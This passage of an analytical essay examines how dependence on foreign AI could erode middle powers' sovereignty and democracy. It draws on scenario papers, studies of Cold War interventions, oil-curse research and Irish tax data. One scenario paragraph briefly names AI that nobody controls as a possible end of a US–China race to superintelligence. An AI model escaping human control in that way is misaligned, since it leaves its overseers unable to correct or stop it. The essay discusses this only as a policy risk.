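- **Slow progress, small premium.** Foreign states would gain the least power. AI would be more like ordinary business software, which is a nuisance to replace but rarely a reason to change a law.

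Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out that the two variables are connected, because progress that depends on huge amounts of compute may be fast and also favour the leader. The world could also move from one combination to another. They conclude that supply-chain chokepoints are worth having in almost every future, above all in those where AI most threatens middle powers.

### Vassals of an AI superpower

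*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (AI Scenarios, 2025) gives a much darker forecast. It assumes that no international agreement prevents the development of dangerous AI, and focuses on what happens if AI takes over most AI research. In that scenario, the best AI produces the fastest improvements, so the leader's advantage can only grow. The United States and China race towards superintelligence, meaning AI advanced enough to give its owner a decisive advantage over every other state. The race ends in one power's permanent dominance, a war started by a rival that sees it is losing, or AI that nobody controls.

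Middle powers can neither win the race to superintelligence nor stop it alone. They can ally with one superpower and hope that it wins, which the paper calls a Vassal's Wager. For the wager to succeed, the patron has to build superintelligence first, keep control of it, avoid a major war and then choose to respect its ally's sovereignty. The ally would have no recourse if the patron broke its word. Even if each of these four conditions had an 80 percent chance, independently of the others, all four would be met only about 41 percent of the time.

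AI Scenarios disagrees with Carnegie about chokepoints. It accepts that Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could delay an AI programme by withholding supplies, but expects the superpowers to build their own supply chains within a few years. Both views may be right about how long it takes to replace a chip industry. A chokepoint that lasted five years would be enough to win a good bargain if the decisive advances came within three years, but not if they took fifteen, unless the country controlling it kept finding new ones.

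The forecast depends on its central assumption, that access to the best AI outweighs everything else in world politics. According to the paper, outcomes become much harder to predict if AI stops improving before it can automate AI research. Even then, the paper forecasts that middle powers will lose diplomatic leverage if foreign companies automate large parts of their economies.

Leicht's argument about sovereignty does not depend on superintelligence. He thinks a European country could grow richer in absolute terms and still be unable to refuse an American demand for land, resources or a military base. In his account, the leading country would use its best AI to improve the next one, and a lead of a few months would let it patent discoveries first and refine products sooner. Those small advantages would compound if the whole economy moved faster. He admits that they might not matter much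 where a factory takes two years to turn a discovery into a product.

Many middle powers hope that spreading AI through their economies will matter as much as inventing it, according to *The AI Balance of Power*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. It warns that AI able to improve itself could leave them too far behind the countries that invent AI to catch up.

Relative weakness alone does not end sovereignty, however, since many independent democracies already have economies less than a hundredth the size of the American one. They can refuse some demands because a break would hurt the United States, because it has little interest in the matter, or because it sees value in keeping its word. Leicht's argument is strongest if AI removes the first reason, as in the worked example, where the larger country's loss shrinks towards nothing. Military use of AI could have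 the same effect. Leicht's *A Roadmap for AI Middle Powers* argues that trade is enough to protect a middle power while AI remains mostly civilian, but not once a country needs models close to the best to defend itself and the great powers withhold them.

### Why dependence might not bring obedience

Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the report on AI-enabled coups, also thinks middle powers will fall far behind by default. But in a post for Forethought, he says access to frontier AI might be enough to keep them economically important, because AI creates little value by itself. A drug designed by AI still needs laboratories, trials, factories, experts and a company that doctors trust. Economists call these complementary inputs, and most of them are outside the United States.

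He argues that the companies that make a general-purpose technology often capture only a small share of the economic surplus, meaning the value it creates beyond what it costs to produce. Competition between AI companies would reduce their share further. He also argues that if most complementary inputs are outside the AI companies' home countries, most of the surplus will be too. Suppose AI created $100 billion of surplus in a middle power. If competing suppliers captured 20 percent of it, local companies, workers and customers would get $80 billion. A single supplier might capture 70 percent, leaving them $30 billion.

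Competition between American companies lowers the price of AI, which is a good reason to doubt that all the gains must go to the country that builds it. It is a weaker reason to expect middle powers to be independent, because the US government could still stop all the companies from supplying them at once, and a country that gains $80 billion from AI has more to lose from a cut-off than one that gains $30 billion. A middle power's own factories and laboratories are useful to the United States, which protects it, but robots may eventually make it easier for the United States to build replacements at home. Davidson therefore argues that middle powers must secure their access to AI, and proposes a plan for doing so.

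Open-weight models limit coercion more directly, since no supplier can withdraw a model that a government has already downloaded. According to *The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian Institute for International Affairs (oiip), advanced AI remains within reach of second-tier states, at least for now, mainly because open-weight models catch up within months. Hindustan Times' *Digital swing states* argues that a group of middle powers could gain better terms by credibly threatening to switch to such models. The threat would be credible only if they already had the chips and engineers to run them, and it would weaken as the downloaded models became outdated. In Chokepoint World, developers would also have found ways to stop others from catching up.

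Dependent countries sometimes bargain well. The United Arab Emirates depends on American chips, but it had the money to buy them and the energy to run them. Leicht credits it with persuading the United States to change its export rules. Few middle powers have as much to offer, and the Emirates' rulers didn't have to defend the deal to voters.

### From lost leverage to lost democracy

Writers on AI and middle powers mostly discuss the loss of sovereignty, not how that loss affects democracy. A country that has to give way to a foreign government may still hold fair elections, so the danger to its democracy depends on what the foreign government wants.

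#### A patron that wants a policy

A patron may want a military base, the end of a tax or a ban on a rival's equipment. It can make these demands of whoever is in office, so it does not need to interfere in the election. But every party then has to offer the same policy on those subjects. The loss to voters grows from small to serious as the patron's demands extend from one tax to defence, trade, policing and the rules for online speech.

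Such bargaining can weaken a parliament even if the patron doesn't care how the country governs itself. Ministers may negotiate access to AI in private, then bring parliament a finished deal and warn that rejecting it means losing that access. They could also claim that the patron forced them into an unpopular policy that they wanted anyway, and voters who can't see the negotiations would not know whom to blame.

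#### A patron that wants a particular government

A deal with today's government may not bind the next one. If the opposition promises to close the patron's base, the patron has a reason to care who wins the election. It has less reason if the main parties agree on whether to keep the base. The most exposed country is therefore one whose parties disagree sharply about the patron, particularly when the patron's demands are too many to negotiate one by one or too embarrassing to write down.

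Dependence lets the patron's local ally offer voters continued or wider access to AI. The patron might widen access during the campaign, or hint that it would restrict access if the other side won. In the worked example, a cut-off costs the country 5 percent of its income. Suppose a voter would bear that loss in full and prefers the opposition by an amount worth 2 percent of her income. If she thinks the patron is 60 percent likely to carry out its threat, her expected loss is 3 percent, and she switches to the ally. If she thinks it is only 20 percent likely, her expected loss is 1 percent, and she stays with the opposition. With a second supplier, even a certain cut-off would cost her only 1 percent, so she would still stay. Voters with strong preferences won't switch in any of these cases, so threats matter most in close elections.

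A state that supplies AI may gain influence over other countries without threatening them. Hirschman observed that industries that depend on exports to a dominant country press their own government to stay on good terms with it. Companies that had built their products on American models would have the same interest, as would towns that relied on a foreign data centre. Much of this pressure would be ordinary lobbying by citizens, so it would be hard to distinguish foreign influence from domestic politics.

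But dependence can also discredit the ally. The calculation above leaves out pride, and voters may count giving in to a threat as a loss in itself. Once a threat is public, the opposition can call the ally a puppet and turn the election into a vote on national independence. Carrying out the threat while the ally is in office would hurt the ally even more, because voters would blame it for the failed services. A careful patron would therefore prefer quiet rewards to open threats, and the ally might pick a public quarrel with the patron to look independent. Theory alone can't settle whether dependence usually helps the ally more than it hurts.

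A state that supplies a country's advanced AI could lose influence there if an allied leader lost a fair election. It therefore has a reason to ignore that leader's attacks on the courts or the press, and perhaps to supply the tools for them. Foreign pressure and democratic backsliding could then reinforce each other. If the supplier is hostile, a leader might also use its threats as an excuse to treat the opposition as foreign agents.

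Dependence on another state's AI could also protect democracy, if that state made access conditional on fair elections. A leader who planned to cancel a vote would then risk losing access, and with it 5 percent of the country's income. Davidson argues that democratic middle powers will want the United States to stay democratic, because a democratic United States is more likely to remain a close ally. If the United States stopped being democratic, these countries would still depend on its AI, and the next American government could use that dependence to support leaders who do not hold fair elections.

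Leicht describes another way AI dependence could threaten a middle power's democracy, even if its patron wants nothing from it. The country could lose jobs to AI run from abroad while adopting too little AI itself to benefit, and the lost tax revenue would leave less for welfare just as more people needed it. Leicht compares this possible outcome to the fall of the Weimar Republic. Germany's democracy was young, and many of its elites had never accepted it, so the comparison is more worrying for new democracies than for old ones.

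## Statistical studies of great powers and other countries' regimes

Political scientists have about two centuries of records for testing whether dependence on a great power helps or harms a weaker country's democracy. Some studies compare periods in which different great powers dominated. Others follow individual countries after a foreign government put a leader in office or tried to sway an election. Most of these records end by 2000, so they help only to the extent that power based on AI works like power based on armies and factories.

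### Democracy under different great powers

Between the world wars, three-quarters of the countries with incomes above $3,000 a head (in 1996 dollars) were democracies. That share was below half during the Cold War, then rose quickly to about 60 percent after the Soviet Union fell. Boix (2011), in *Democracy, Development, and the International System*, attributes these swings to what the great powers of each period wanted from weaker states.

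He asks how much more democratic countries became as they grew richer, and whether this depended on the great powers of the time. His main sample has 989 observations of 148 sovereign countries, taken ten years apart between 1820 and 2000. He measures democracy with the Polity index, a widely used score of political institutions, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. His regressions compare each country with itself at other dates and remove changes that affected every country in the same year. The table converts his estimates into the predicted change in a country's score ten years after its income doubles.

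| Great powers of the period | Years | Change in score when income doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Authoritarian powers dominate | 1800–1848 | −0.02 |
| Alliances mix democracies and autocracies | 1849–1917 | +0.06 |
| Democratic and authoritarian blocs compete | 1933–1990 | +0.07 |
| All great powers are democratic | 1918–1932, 1991–2000 | +0.12 |

In the first period, the monarchies of the Holy Alliance sent troops against liberal revolts in Naples, Spain and elsewhere, and growth brought no democracy. The difference between the last two rows is less certain, with a 95 percent range from almost zero to about twice the estimate.

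Some of this effect may come from countries copying their neighbours. When Boix controls for the share of democracies on each continent, the estimated effect of the first two kinds of order on transitions to democracy shrinks by about a third. His classification also takes some judgement. He treats the 1990s as a decade when every great power was democratic, although China was a one-party state. Now that China has the second-largest stock of AI compute, the present looks more like his third row than his fourth.

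Boix argues that a democratic great power prefers democratic clients because its own voters care about rights and elections abroad. An elected client may change sides when the opposition wins, but that matters little if there is no rival for it to join. If there is a rival, the great power may prefer a friendly dictator, especially in poor countries where it fears that the alternative is revolution. The United States followed both policies in South Korea. In 1979 and 1980 it worried about another Iran and preferred the authoritarian government. In 1987, when South Korea was richer, it strongly supported the country's move to democracy.

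Alliances show a similar pattern. Countries allied with the United States were more likely to become democratic. They were also less likely to lose democracy, except during the Cold War, when Boix's estimates suggest a slightly higher risk. Soviet allies were less likely to become democratic, and Soviet occupation lowered a country's score by almost 0.2. Alliances with Britain, France, Germany or Japan made no measurable difference. But governments choose their allies, and a dictator who feared a communist revolt had good reason to seek American protection, so the United States may not have caused all of the Cold War result.

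### Sudden shifts in power

A *hegemonic shock* is a sudden rise or fall in the relative power of a leading state. The political scientist Seva Gunitsky argues in *From Shocks to Waves* (2014) that such shocks help to explain why democracy, fascism and communism each spread in bursts during the twentieth century. A rising power can impose its system by force, as the Soviet Union did in Eastern Europe in the late 1940s, or win governments over with trade and aid, as the United States did with the Marshall Plan. Its success can also attract imitators even if it does very little to spread its system. Germany's recovery in the 1930s, while the United States was stuck in the Depression, made fascism attractive to people in other countries.

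Gunitsky tests the idea on up to 7,144 country-year observations from 1900 to 2000. He relates each country's Polity score, on its original −10 to 10 scale, to the previous year's change in the American share of the leading states' combined power. His main measure of power is an index of military and industrial strength. *Robustness Checks*, the article's statistical supplement, puts the coefficient on this change at about 2.6, with a standard error of 0.7. If the share runs from 0 to 1, as the size of the estimates suggests, a rise of ten percentage points in one year would raise the average country's score by about a quarter of a point. The same rise spread over five years would raise it by about a third of a point.

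Those are small changes on a 21-point scale. But a small average change can result from a few countries changing completely while many others do not change at all, which is roughly what happens in a wave of democratisation.

The direction of the effect depends on whose power grows. In versions that compare each country with itself over time, a ten-point American gain over five years raises the average score by about 0.2 points. A Soviet gain of the same size lowers it by about 0.5, and a gain by Nazi Germany lowers it by about 0.6. The German figure comes from only 521 observations and is very imprecise. When Gunitsky uses yearly changes instead, he can't distinguish the German effect from zero.

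He also tests the result with other measures and controls. When he replaces the strength index with economic output, the American effect stays significant in five of six versions. When he controls for each country's score from the previous year, it is significant in all six, although the main estimate drops from 2.6 to 1.0. The result is weakest when he classifies countries as either democracies or not and controls for region and culture. There the estimate is about 1.5 times its standard error, so chance could easily explain it.

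The thousands of observations make the evidence look stronger than it is, because every country faces the same change in American power in a given year. That change has only about a hundred values, one for each year, and the theory depends mostly on four shocks: the two world wars, the Great Depression and the Soviet collapse. Gunitsky's standard errors account for repeated observations of the same country, but not for correlation between countries in the same year.

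One of the four shocks, the fall in Soviet power, is doubtful as a cause. *Roundtable, Volume X, No. 22* (Hyde, Edelstein and colleagues, 2019) discusses Gunitsky's 2017 book *Aftershocks*, which extends the argument. One reviewer, Kyle Lascurettes, points out that Soviet power fell mostly between 1990 and 1992, when Eastern European countries were already abandoning communism, so the regime changes may have caused the shock. Gunitsky accepts that Soviet domestic reforms set off the shock, but replies that a wave of regime changes in other countries still followed the decline of a great power, as in his earlier cases.

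*Democratic Waves in Historical Perspective* (Gunitsky, 2018) counts thirteen democratic waves and traces some of them to links between countries rather than to a change among the great powers. Democratic waves also tend to recede, because some countries that join them lack the institutions to sustain democracy.

If these results carry over to AI, its concentration in the United States is not a bad sign in itself, since growth in American power went with more democracy abroad. But V-Dem's experts now see the United States moving towards autocracy. In the twentieth century, the leading democracy never weakened its own institutions while it remained the strongest state, so neither Boix nor Gunitsky could estimate how this would affect its allies. China is another gap in the record. Gunitsky wrote in the roundtable that China had so far preferred business partnerships to spreading its own system,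 though he doubted that this restraint would last.

Gunitsky says his argument won't apply to a century without sudden great-power crises. The shocks he studied would therefore be a poor guide if AI shifted power between states over thirty years, but a better one if a single country pulled far ahead in two or three.

### When foreign governments pick leaders

Growing American power may have encouraged democracy in general, but American support for a particular leader seems to have discouraged it. Such support was common. *Persistent Failure?* (Malis, Querubin and Satyanath 2020), a review of research on foreign intervention, reports that the CIA had installed the government or was propping it up in 20 percent of country-years (one country in one year) during the Cold War, and the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, in another 10 percent. The underlying data contain 60 episodes of CIA intervention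 and 25 of KGB intervention between 1946 and 1989.

Easterly, Satyanath and Berger (2008), in *Superpower Interventions and their Consequences for Democracy*, studied 127 countries, including 24 where the CIA had helped install leaders and 16 where the KGB had. They divided 1950 to 1989 into five-year periods and compared democracy in the period after an intervention with the level they would have expected without one.

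Superpowers may have intervened in countries where democracy was already weak or about to fail, so Easterly and colleagues controlled for how democratic a country was at the time. They also used instruments, which are outside factors that make an intervention more likely but should not affect democracy in any other way. They concluded that American and Soviet interventions each reduced democracy by about 33 percent.

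A later, more cautious paper, *Do superpower interventions have short and long term consequences for democracy?* (Berger, Corvalan and colleagues, 2013), again finds significant declines in democracy when the United States propped up a leader. The Soviet effect is similar in size but not robustly significant. Because there were fewer Soviet interventions to study, this is only weak evidence that they did less harm. The decline fades once an intervention ends, so long interventions do most of the damage. A country that kept a foreign leader in office by supplying AI might never have an obvious moment to stop, since renewing a contract attracts less attention than a coup.

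Berger, Easterly and colleagues (2013) found in *Commercial Imperialism?* that countries imported much more from the United States after CIA interventions, while their total exports to it did not change. The increase was concentrated in industries where American producers had a comparative disadvantage, which suggests that political influence rather than price won the sales. A government that owed its position to a foreign state might likewise keep buying AI from that state's companies after a better or cheaper model appeared elsewhere.

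#### Elections

Foreign powers have also tried to help one side win an election, a practice known as partisan electoral intervention. The political scientist Dov Levin counted 117 such attempts between 1946 and 2000, affecting about one in nine competitive national elections. The United States made 81 of them, and the Soviet Union or Russia made the rest. He estimated that a great power's help raised the favoured side's vote by about 3 percentage points on average, enough to change the winner of a close election.

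The average covers only elections that a great power considered worth intervening in, usually with the cooperation of a local party. It is probably a poor guide to countries where no serious party wants foreign help. In later work, Levin linked covert interventions to a higher risk of democratic breakdown afterwards, but found no clear effect for open ones. An open offer or threat at least lets voters and the opposition respond. Levin's data also come from a time when great powers used tools such as radio broadcasts and campaign cash, so experiments are needed to test whether AI makes such interference more persuasive.

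Threats are closer to what an AI supplier could do. Malis and colleagues cite a finding that foreign actors tried to influence 8 percent of post-war national elections by threatening to withhold aid or something else of value. Access to AI would fit that description. The figure doesn't measure how often voters gave in to the threats.

Two of the best-known American efforts were in Italy and Japan, which are now rich middle powers. During the Cold War, the CIA secretly paid Italy's Christian Democrats and Japan's Liberal Democrats. Both countries kept competitive elections, and in both the favoured party stayed in power for decades. American money was at most one reason for that, but both cases fit quite well with the earlier worry about patrons, that elections can survive foreign interference but become less likely to change the government.

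#### Regime change by force

Alexander Downes and Jonathan Monten (2013) studied cases in which one government forcibly removed another country's leader but left the country formally independent. An extended version of their data lists 95 openly imposed changes of leader between 1816 and 2000, and 57 covert American attempts, of which 25 succeeded. Downes and Monten found that such changes did not, on average, make countries more democratic. The exceptions tended to be countries that were already fairly rich and not deeply divided, where the intervening power built democratic institutions instead of just replacing the leader.

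Countries that suffer regime change are usually in trouble beforehand, so a simple before-and-after comparison can make the intervener look responsible for a collapse that was coming anyway. The finding is also about whether outsiders can create democracy, so it is only indirectly relevant to whether they could destroy it in a country like Canada. It does suggest that domestic conditions matter a good deal even when a foreign army has decided who governs.

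Malis and colleagues find that interventions across this literature overwhelmingly fail to achieve their stated aims. They suggest that flawed statistics or policymakers' repeated mistakes may explain the pattern. Researchers may also have misjudged what the interveners wanted. A patron that says it wants democracy but really wants military bases or a reliable vote at the United Nations may count a compliant dictator as a success.

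That would also reconcile the studies of interventions with Gunitsky's results. A strong United States can inspire imitation and reward reform in many countries while protecting useful autocrats in others. Imitation and rewards for reform would be the main effects in countries on which the United States makes no particular demands.

### Ties and threats

The political scientists Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way distinguish Western *leverage* over a country, meaning how vulnerable its government is to Western pressure, from *linkage*, the density of the country's economic, political and personal ties to the West. They compared 35 regimes after the Cold War that held real elections but tilted them heavily in the government's favour. Most of the regimes with dense ties became democratic. Where the West had leverage but few ties, governments often made the minimum concessions that outsiders demanded,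 such as a cleaner election, and gave up little power.

They argue that ties give some people a personal stake in how other countries view their government. Students who have studied abroad, exporters and journalists with foreign readers all suffer if their government becomes an outcast, and they make sure that the outside world hears about abuses. AI dependence would increase a supplier's leverage at once, but it would do much less to increase linkage, because a ministry can rent a model from a company in California without its officials getting to know any American judges, editors or party workers.

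Trade also seems too weak a tie to protect democracy by itself. Boix finds no significant effect of average tariffs, whether worldwide or by region, between 1865 and 2000. The test is crude because a regional average reveals little about any one country's ties. But even very close ties have limits, as Hungary's democracy deteriorated for years after 2010 inside the European Union, which had given it money, open borders and a common market.

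Levitsky and Way also studied a period in which the West dominated and mostly favoured democracy. If a supplier state didn't care whether its clients held fair elections, close ties to it might not protect their democratic institutions.

Douglas Gibler argues that threats to a country's territory also push it towards centralised rule. In his account, frightened citizens accept a large army, the opposition rallies behind the government, and leaders use the moment to remove institutions that can block them. He also argues that peaceful borders often come before democracy, which would make some of the peace between democracies a cause of their democracy rather than a result. His statistical work links territorial threats to larger armies and fewer checks on the executive.

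Some middle powers fit this argument badly. South Korea and Taiwan both became democracies while a neighbour claimed all their territory. American protection may have made the danger easier to bear, so a middle power that came to doubt its protector could be worse off than either was. Gibler's argument is also of little use for understanding a country like Australia, whose neighbours don't claim its land. Its government might call falling behind in AI a national emergency, but voters may not react to another country's lead in computing as they would to tanks at the border.

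*War and Democratic Backsliding* (Benmelech and Monteiro, 2026) offers more recent evidence on war, which points in a somewhat different direction. Using data on all conflicts since 1948, it finds that democracy weakens as soon as a conflict starts, keeps eroding for nearly a decade and doesn't recover. The means include press censorship, purges of judges and suspended constitutions.

But Benmelech and Monteiro find this decline only in first-time conflicts, wars within a country, conflicts in highly divided societies and conflicts that the government wins. The result for wars within countries counts against the view that a foreign enemy would do the same damage. It does not refute Gibler, because data on conflicts would not include threats that never lead to fighting, and a middle power facing a state with much better AI may be more likely to face that kind of threat. The result for governments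 that win is perhaps the most worrying, because if AI made it easier for governments to defeat internal opponents, more conflicts might end in the way that Benmelech and Monteiro associate with lasting harm.

### Rich democracies and a wider power gap

Most of the middle powers in question are rich, and many have been democracies for generations. Few such countries have ever lost their democracy, under foreign pressure or otherwise. Of the 53 countries that were democratic in 1960, Boix counts 45 that were democratic thirty years later. Seven of the eight failures were newly independent states that became authoritarian within eight years of independence. Comparing two dates misses democracies that fell and recovered in between, such as Greece, where army officers seized power in 1967. Even so, established democracies have a good record through four decades of superpower rivalry.

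Boix also finds that democratic breakdown keeps getting less likely as income rises, even above $10,000 a head. The stabilising effect of income was nearly as strong during the Cold War as in periods when all the great powers were democratic. This is probably the most reassuring statistical result for a country like Norway or Japan.

However, wealth's protective effect on democracy may not survive advanced AI. Boix argues that wealth protects democracy because rich societies tend to be more equal and their capital is more mobile. He also associates development with a skilled workforce and a diversified economy. If income shifted to the owners of AI, as Drago and Laine expect, a country could stay rich on average but lose much of what made its wealth protective. The data cannot rule this out, because every country that has been rich in that way so far has also been rich in oil or something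 similar.

The data are also poorly suited to detecting slow damage. Boix's observations are ten years apart and stop in 2000, before most of the gradual backsliding that V-Dem now records. The studies of CIA and KGB interventions cover the Cold War, when a superpower that wanted a different government often looked for a general or a party to pay. A leader who weakens the courts over ten years while a foreign supplier ignores it would be hard to find in any of these datasets.

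The future gap in power could also be larger than any in these samples. In Gunitsky's model, each additional percentage point of American power has the same effect, whether the American share rises from 30 to 40 percent or from 80 to 90. Writers such as Leicht instead expect a weaker country's position to change sharply once it has nothing left that the leader needs. Regressions on twentieth-century data cannot settle this disagreement, because even the weaker allies of that period had soldiers, bases, markets or votes to offer.

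Boix also found that countries that depended heavily on oil exports were less likely to become democratic, but that oil had no measurable effect on whether existing democracies broke down. This result is relevant to the comparison between AI and oil.

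## Statistical studies of state revenue, mass armies and surveillance technology

Drago and Laine's theory of the intelligence curse holds that AI will lead governments to neglect their citizens. Much of the support for it comes from research on oil, but political scientists still argue about whether oil has that effect. If rulers become less accountable when they need people less, accountability should also have fallen when armies stopped needing so many soldiers and when police got better surveillance technology.

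### Does oil hinder democracy?

Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997. Those that relied more on oil exports were more authoritarian, and not only in the Middle East. One explanation is that a government with oil money can keep taxes low, so people have less reason to demand a say in how it spends them. It can also afford more patronage and police.

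Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) that oil states may have differed from other countries long before anyone drilled there. They therefore compared each country with itself as its resource income rose and fell, using data going back to 1800. Among 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals, they found only eight where democracy seemed to fall as resource income rose. The two rose together in 19, and there was no clear pattern in 26. Their regressions on 163 countries also showed no harm to democracy from oil.

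Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reran the same data and concluded that each side was right about a different period. Oil had no clear effect on democracy until about 1980, but has hindered it since. This is hard to see in the full dataset because countries produced little oil in most of the years it covers. No country produced $100 worth of oil per person (in 2007 dollars) until 1918. Only four produced that much in 1949, compared with 49 in 2006.

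They think the change came when governments gained control of oil profits. Until the late 1960s, a few large oil companies kept most of the profit from oil produced outside the West. Governments then nationalised the industry or renegotiated their contracts, and by one estimate the governments' share of the profits rose from 50 percent in the early 1960s to 98 percent by 1974.

Andersen and Ross also argue that oil states should be compared with other countries rather than with their own past. Oil states became more democratic on average after the mid-1970s, but other countries moved further and faster, so looking only at oil states' own histories makes oil seem harmless. After 1980, countries with little or no oil became democratic at more than twice the rate of those producing at least $100 worth per person. With a threshold of $500, the rate was five times as high.

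The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. An increase of about $2,600 in oil income per person lowers a country's democracy score over five years by one point out of 100 if the break comes in 1980, and by 4.7 points if it comes in 1984. Andersen and Ross also acknowledge that they can't prove nationalisation caused the change, and oil prices soared in the same decade. But the political scientist Ranjit Lall reanalysed the data, using statistical methods to fill in missing values, and also found that oil hindered democracy only after the nationalisations.

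Other evidence also suggests that government revenue matters more than oil itself. *Taxation, non-tax revenue and democracy* (Prichard, Salardi and Segal, 2018) used better revenue data and found that changes in government revenue, rather than resource income itself, drive the curse. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) studied 36 countries whose oil production had peaked, and 33 were more democratic ten years later. Democracy was spreading elsewhere too, but the paper avoids Haber and Menaldo's mistake by also comparing these countries with the wider trend. After 15 years they had gained an average of 9 percentage points relative to that trend, and the larger producers about 20.

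The theory also depends on people demanding more from a government that taxes them. Jonathan Weigel's *The Participation Dividend of Taxation* (2020) reports an experiment on this in a large Congolese city where hardly anyone paid property tax. The government sent tax collectors to a random subset of 356 neighbourhoods. Residents there were about 5 percentage points more likely to attend a public meeting with officials or to submit an assessment of the government's work. The experiment measured what citizens did, so it is weaker evidence about whether officials listened.

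#### What the oil research implies for AI

The oil research is fairly reassuring for a middle power that is already a democracy. Andersen and Ross cite several studies that, like Boix, find oil has no average effect on existing democracies. But an average can hide exceptions such as Venezuela, which had held competitive elections for four decades when Hugo Chávez took office in 1999. Oil money then helped him pay for popular programmes while he weakened the courts and the legislature.

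The research also suggests that a curse requires the government to control the income. A state that rents AI from abroad is more like an oil producer before the 1970s, when foreign companies took most of the profit. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison to twentieth-century oil concessions, but notes that oil companies had to come to the countries that had oil and pay for access, while AI companies offer governments a product they developed themselves. A government that seized a foreign data centre would get buildings and ageing chips, but not a supply of new models.

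### Norway and Ireland

Norway shows that a democracy can collect large oil revenues and stay accountable, but it limits how much of that money its politicians can spend. The government pays its oil income into a savings fund. Under a rule adopted in 2001, it aims to spend only the fund's expected return, now set at 3 percent a year. Norwegians also pay high taxes on income and consumption, so the government still needs its taxpayers. Parliament could change the spending rule with an ordinary vote, so the rule depends on the same institutions that it helps to protect.

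Ireland's situation is closer to what a middle power might face in an AI economy, because much of its revenue comes from a few foreign companies. Corporation tax made up almost a third of Irish tax receipts in 2025, according to *Corporation Tax* (2026), a report from Revenue, the country's tax authority. The ten largest payers paid €18.6 billion, or 56 percent of all corporation tax. These figures exclude back taxes that Apple paid after a European court ruling.

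Revenue's *Headline Results 2025* puts all tax receipts at €106 billion, so those ten companies paid about 18 percent of the total. The Irish Times' *State's total tax revenue has doubled since 2015* (2026) reports that Ireland's statistics office counts €137 billion, which would make their share about 14 percent.

Cronin (2026), in *More concentration, more risk*, written for Ireland's budget watchdog, estimates that three corporate groups paid 46 percent of the country's corporation tax in 2024. The Irish Times' *US firms Apple, Microsoft and Eli Lilly paid almost 50%* (2026) names the three. Cronin warns that the tech companies' future profits depend partly on whether their spending on AI pays off, and that changes in American tax and trade policy could affect where all three groups locate. Receipts were still rising in November 2026, when the government collected a record €10.8 billion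 in corporation tax, up from about €10 billion a year earlier, according to The Irish Times' *Corporate tax surges to €10.8bn as new top-up rate feeds through* (2026).

The Irish government relies on corporation tax for everyday spending. The Irish Fiscal Advisory Council's *Fiscal Assessment Report June 2026* (2026) shows a surplus of €8.7 billion for 2026. Without what the council calls excess corporation tax, the part that Ireland's domestic economy doesn't explain, there would be a deficit of €11.3 billion. The government plans to spend 90 percent of the corporation tax it expects between 2028 and 2030, according to The Irish Times' *‘Jenga budgeting’ and spare a thought for Kenny Jacobs* (2026). It would therefore quickly be in financial trouble if one of the largest payers left.

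This reliance may already affect policy. In 2016 the European Commission ordered Ireland to collect up to €13 billion in back taxes from Apple. The Irish government appealed with parliament's support and finally lost in 2024. Ministers said they were defending the country's right to set its own tax rules, which its largest corporate taxpayers also wanted. But Sinn Féin, then in opposition, opposed the appeal and was able to campaign on the issue. Elections remain competitive, and V-Dem classes Ireland as a liberal democracy.

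Ireland's government still depends on ordinary taxpayers, so Ireland isn't a rentier state. Income tax brought in €36.6 billion in 2025 and value added tax another €22.9 billion. Like Norway, Ireland was an established democracy before the money arrived. Their experience is therefore weak evidence about newer democracies and countries where income from work collapses.

### How much data centres pay

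Companies pay corporation tax in Ireland on the profits they record there, including profits from patents and software that their Irish subsidiaries own. These profits, not the country's many data centres, explain its tax receipts. A state that hosted data centres while companies recorded the profits elsewhere would collect much less.

Northern Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centres, gives a sense of how much revenue they can provide. Virginia's legislative audit commission reported in 2024 that data centres supplied from less than 1 percent to 31 percent of local revenue in five localities where the industry was established. The top of that range is comparable to oil's share in Norway. But these are local governments with small budgets, and they can tax the computers inside the buildings. Loudoun County, at the centre of the cluster, was collecting somewhat under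 $1 billion a year from data centres around 2025, which would be less than 1 percent of Irish tax receipts.

| Government and source of money | Share of revenue |
|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia, oil | 75% |
| Ireland, all corporation tax | almost 33% |
| Five Virginian localities, data centres | under 1% to 31% |
| Norway, oil | about 30% |
| Ireland, ten largest corporate taxpayers | about 18% |
| Ireland, if data centres paid it as much as they pay Loudoun County | under 1% |

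These governments define revenue differently, so small gaps between the rows mean little. But the gap between the last row and the others is too large for different definitions to explain.

Hosts also give up revenue to attract data centres. Virginia's sales tax exemption saved data centre owners about $928 million in the 2023 financial year. As long as companies can choose among several locations, competition between hosts will tend to keep taxes low. A host with spare electricity could probably charge more if few other places had any.

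Compute revenue is therefore far too small for a national government to stop depending on its taxpayers. At the 15 percent minimum rate that now applies to large companies, a host country would need to tax about €124 billion of profit a year to collect what Ireland gets from its ten largest corporate taxpayers. That could happen if AI companies became far more profitable and recorded the profits where they ran their servers, though their home governments would want to tax those profits too.

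### Mass armies, votes and taxes

Rulers have also needed people as soldiers, and technology has changed that need before. In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2014), Massimiliano Onorato, Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage studied the size of armies in thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000. Armies grew in the nineteenth century as railways let states move and supply huge numbers of men. They shrank in the late twentieth century, when missiles and guided weapons could destroy targets from a distance. The French Revolution, which historians often credit with creating the mass army, made little difference to the share of the population that served.

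Voting rights have only sometimes followed conscription, which is mixed evidence for the theory that governments grant rights in exchange for service. Russia introduced universal conscription in 1874 but had no elected national parliament until 1906. Britain extended the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884 while it relied on volunteers, then gave it to nearly all adult men in 1918, two years after it began conscription. In 1917, Canada's wartime government gave the vote to soldiers' female relatives but took it away from many citizens born in enemy countries.

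In *Workers of the World, Unite!* (2014), Toke Aidt and Peter Jensen tested several explanations for why European governments extended the vote between 1820 and 1938. They found strong evidence that governments did so when revolutions broke out in neighbouring countries, as Acemoglu and Robinson's theory predicts, but only some evidence that war led to reform. Fear of revolt therefore seems to have mattered more than the need for soldiers, although conscription could also increase that fear by training the poor to use weapons.

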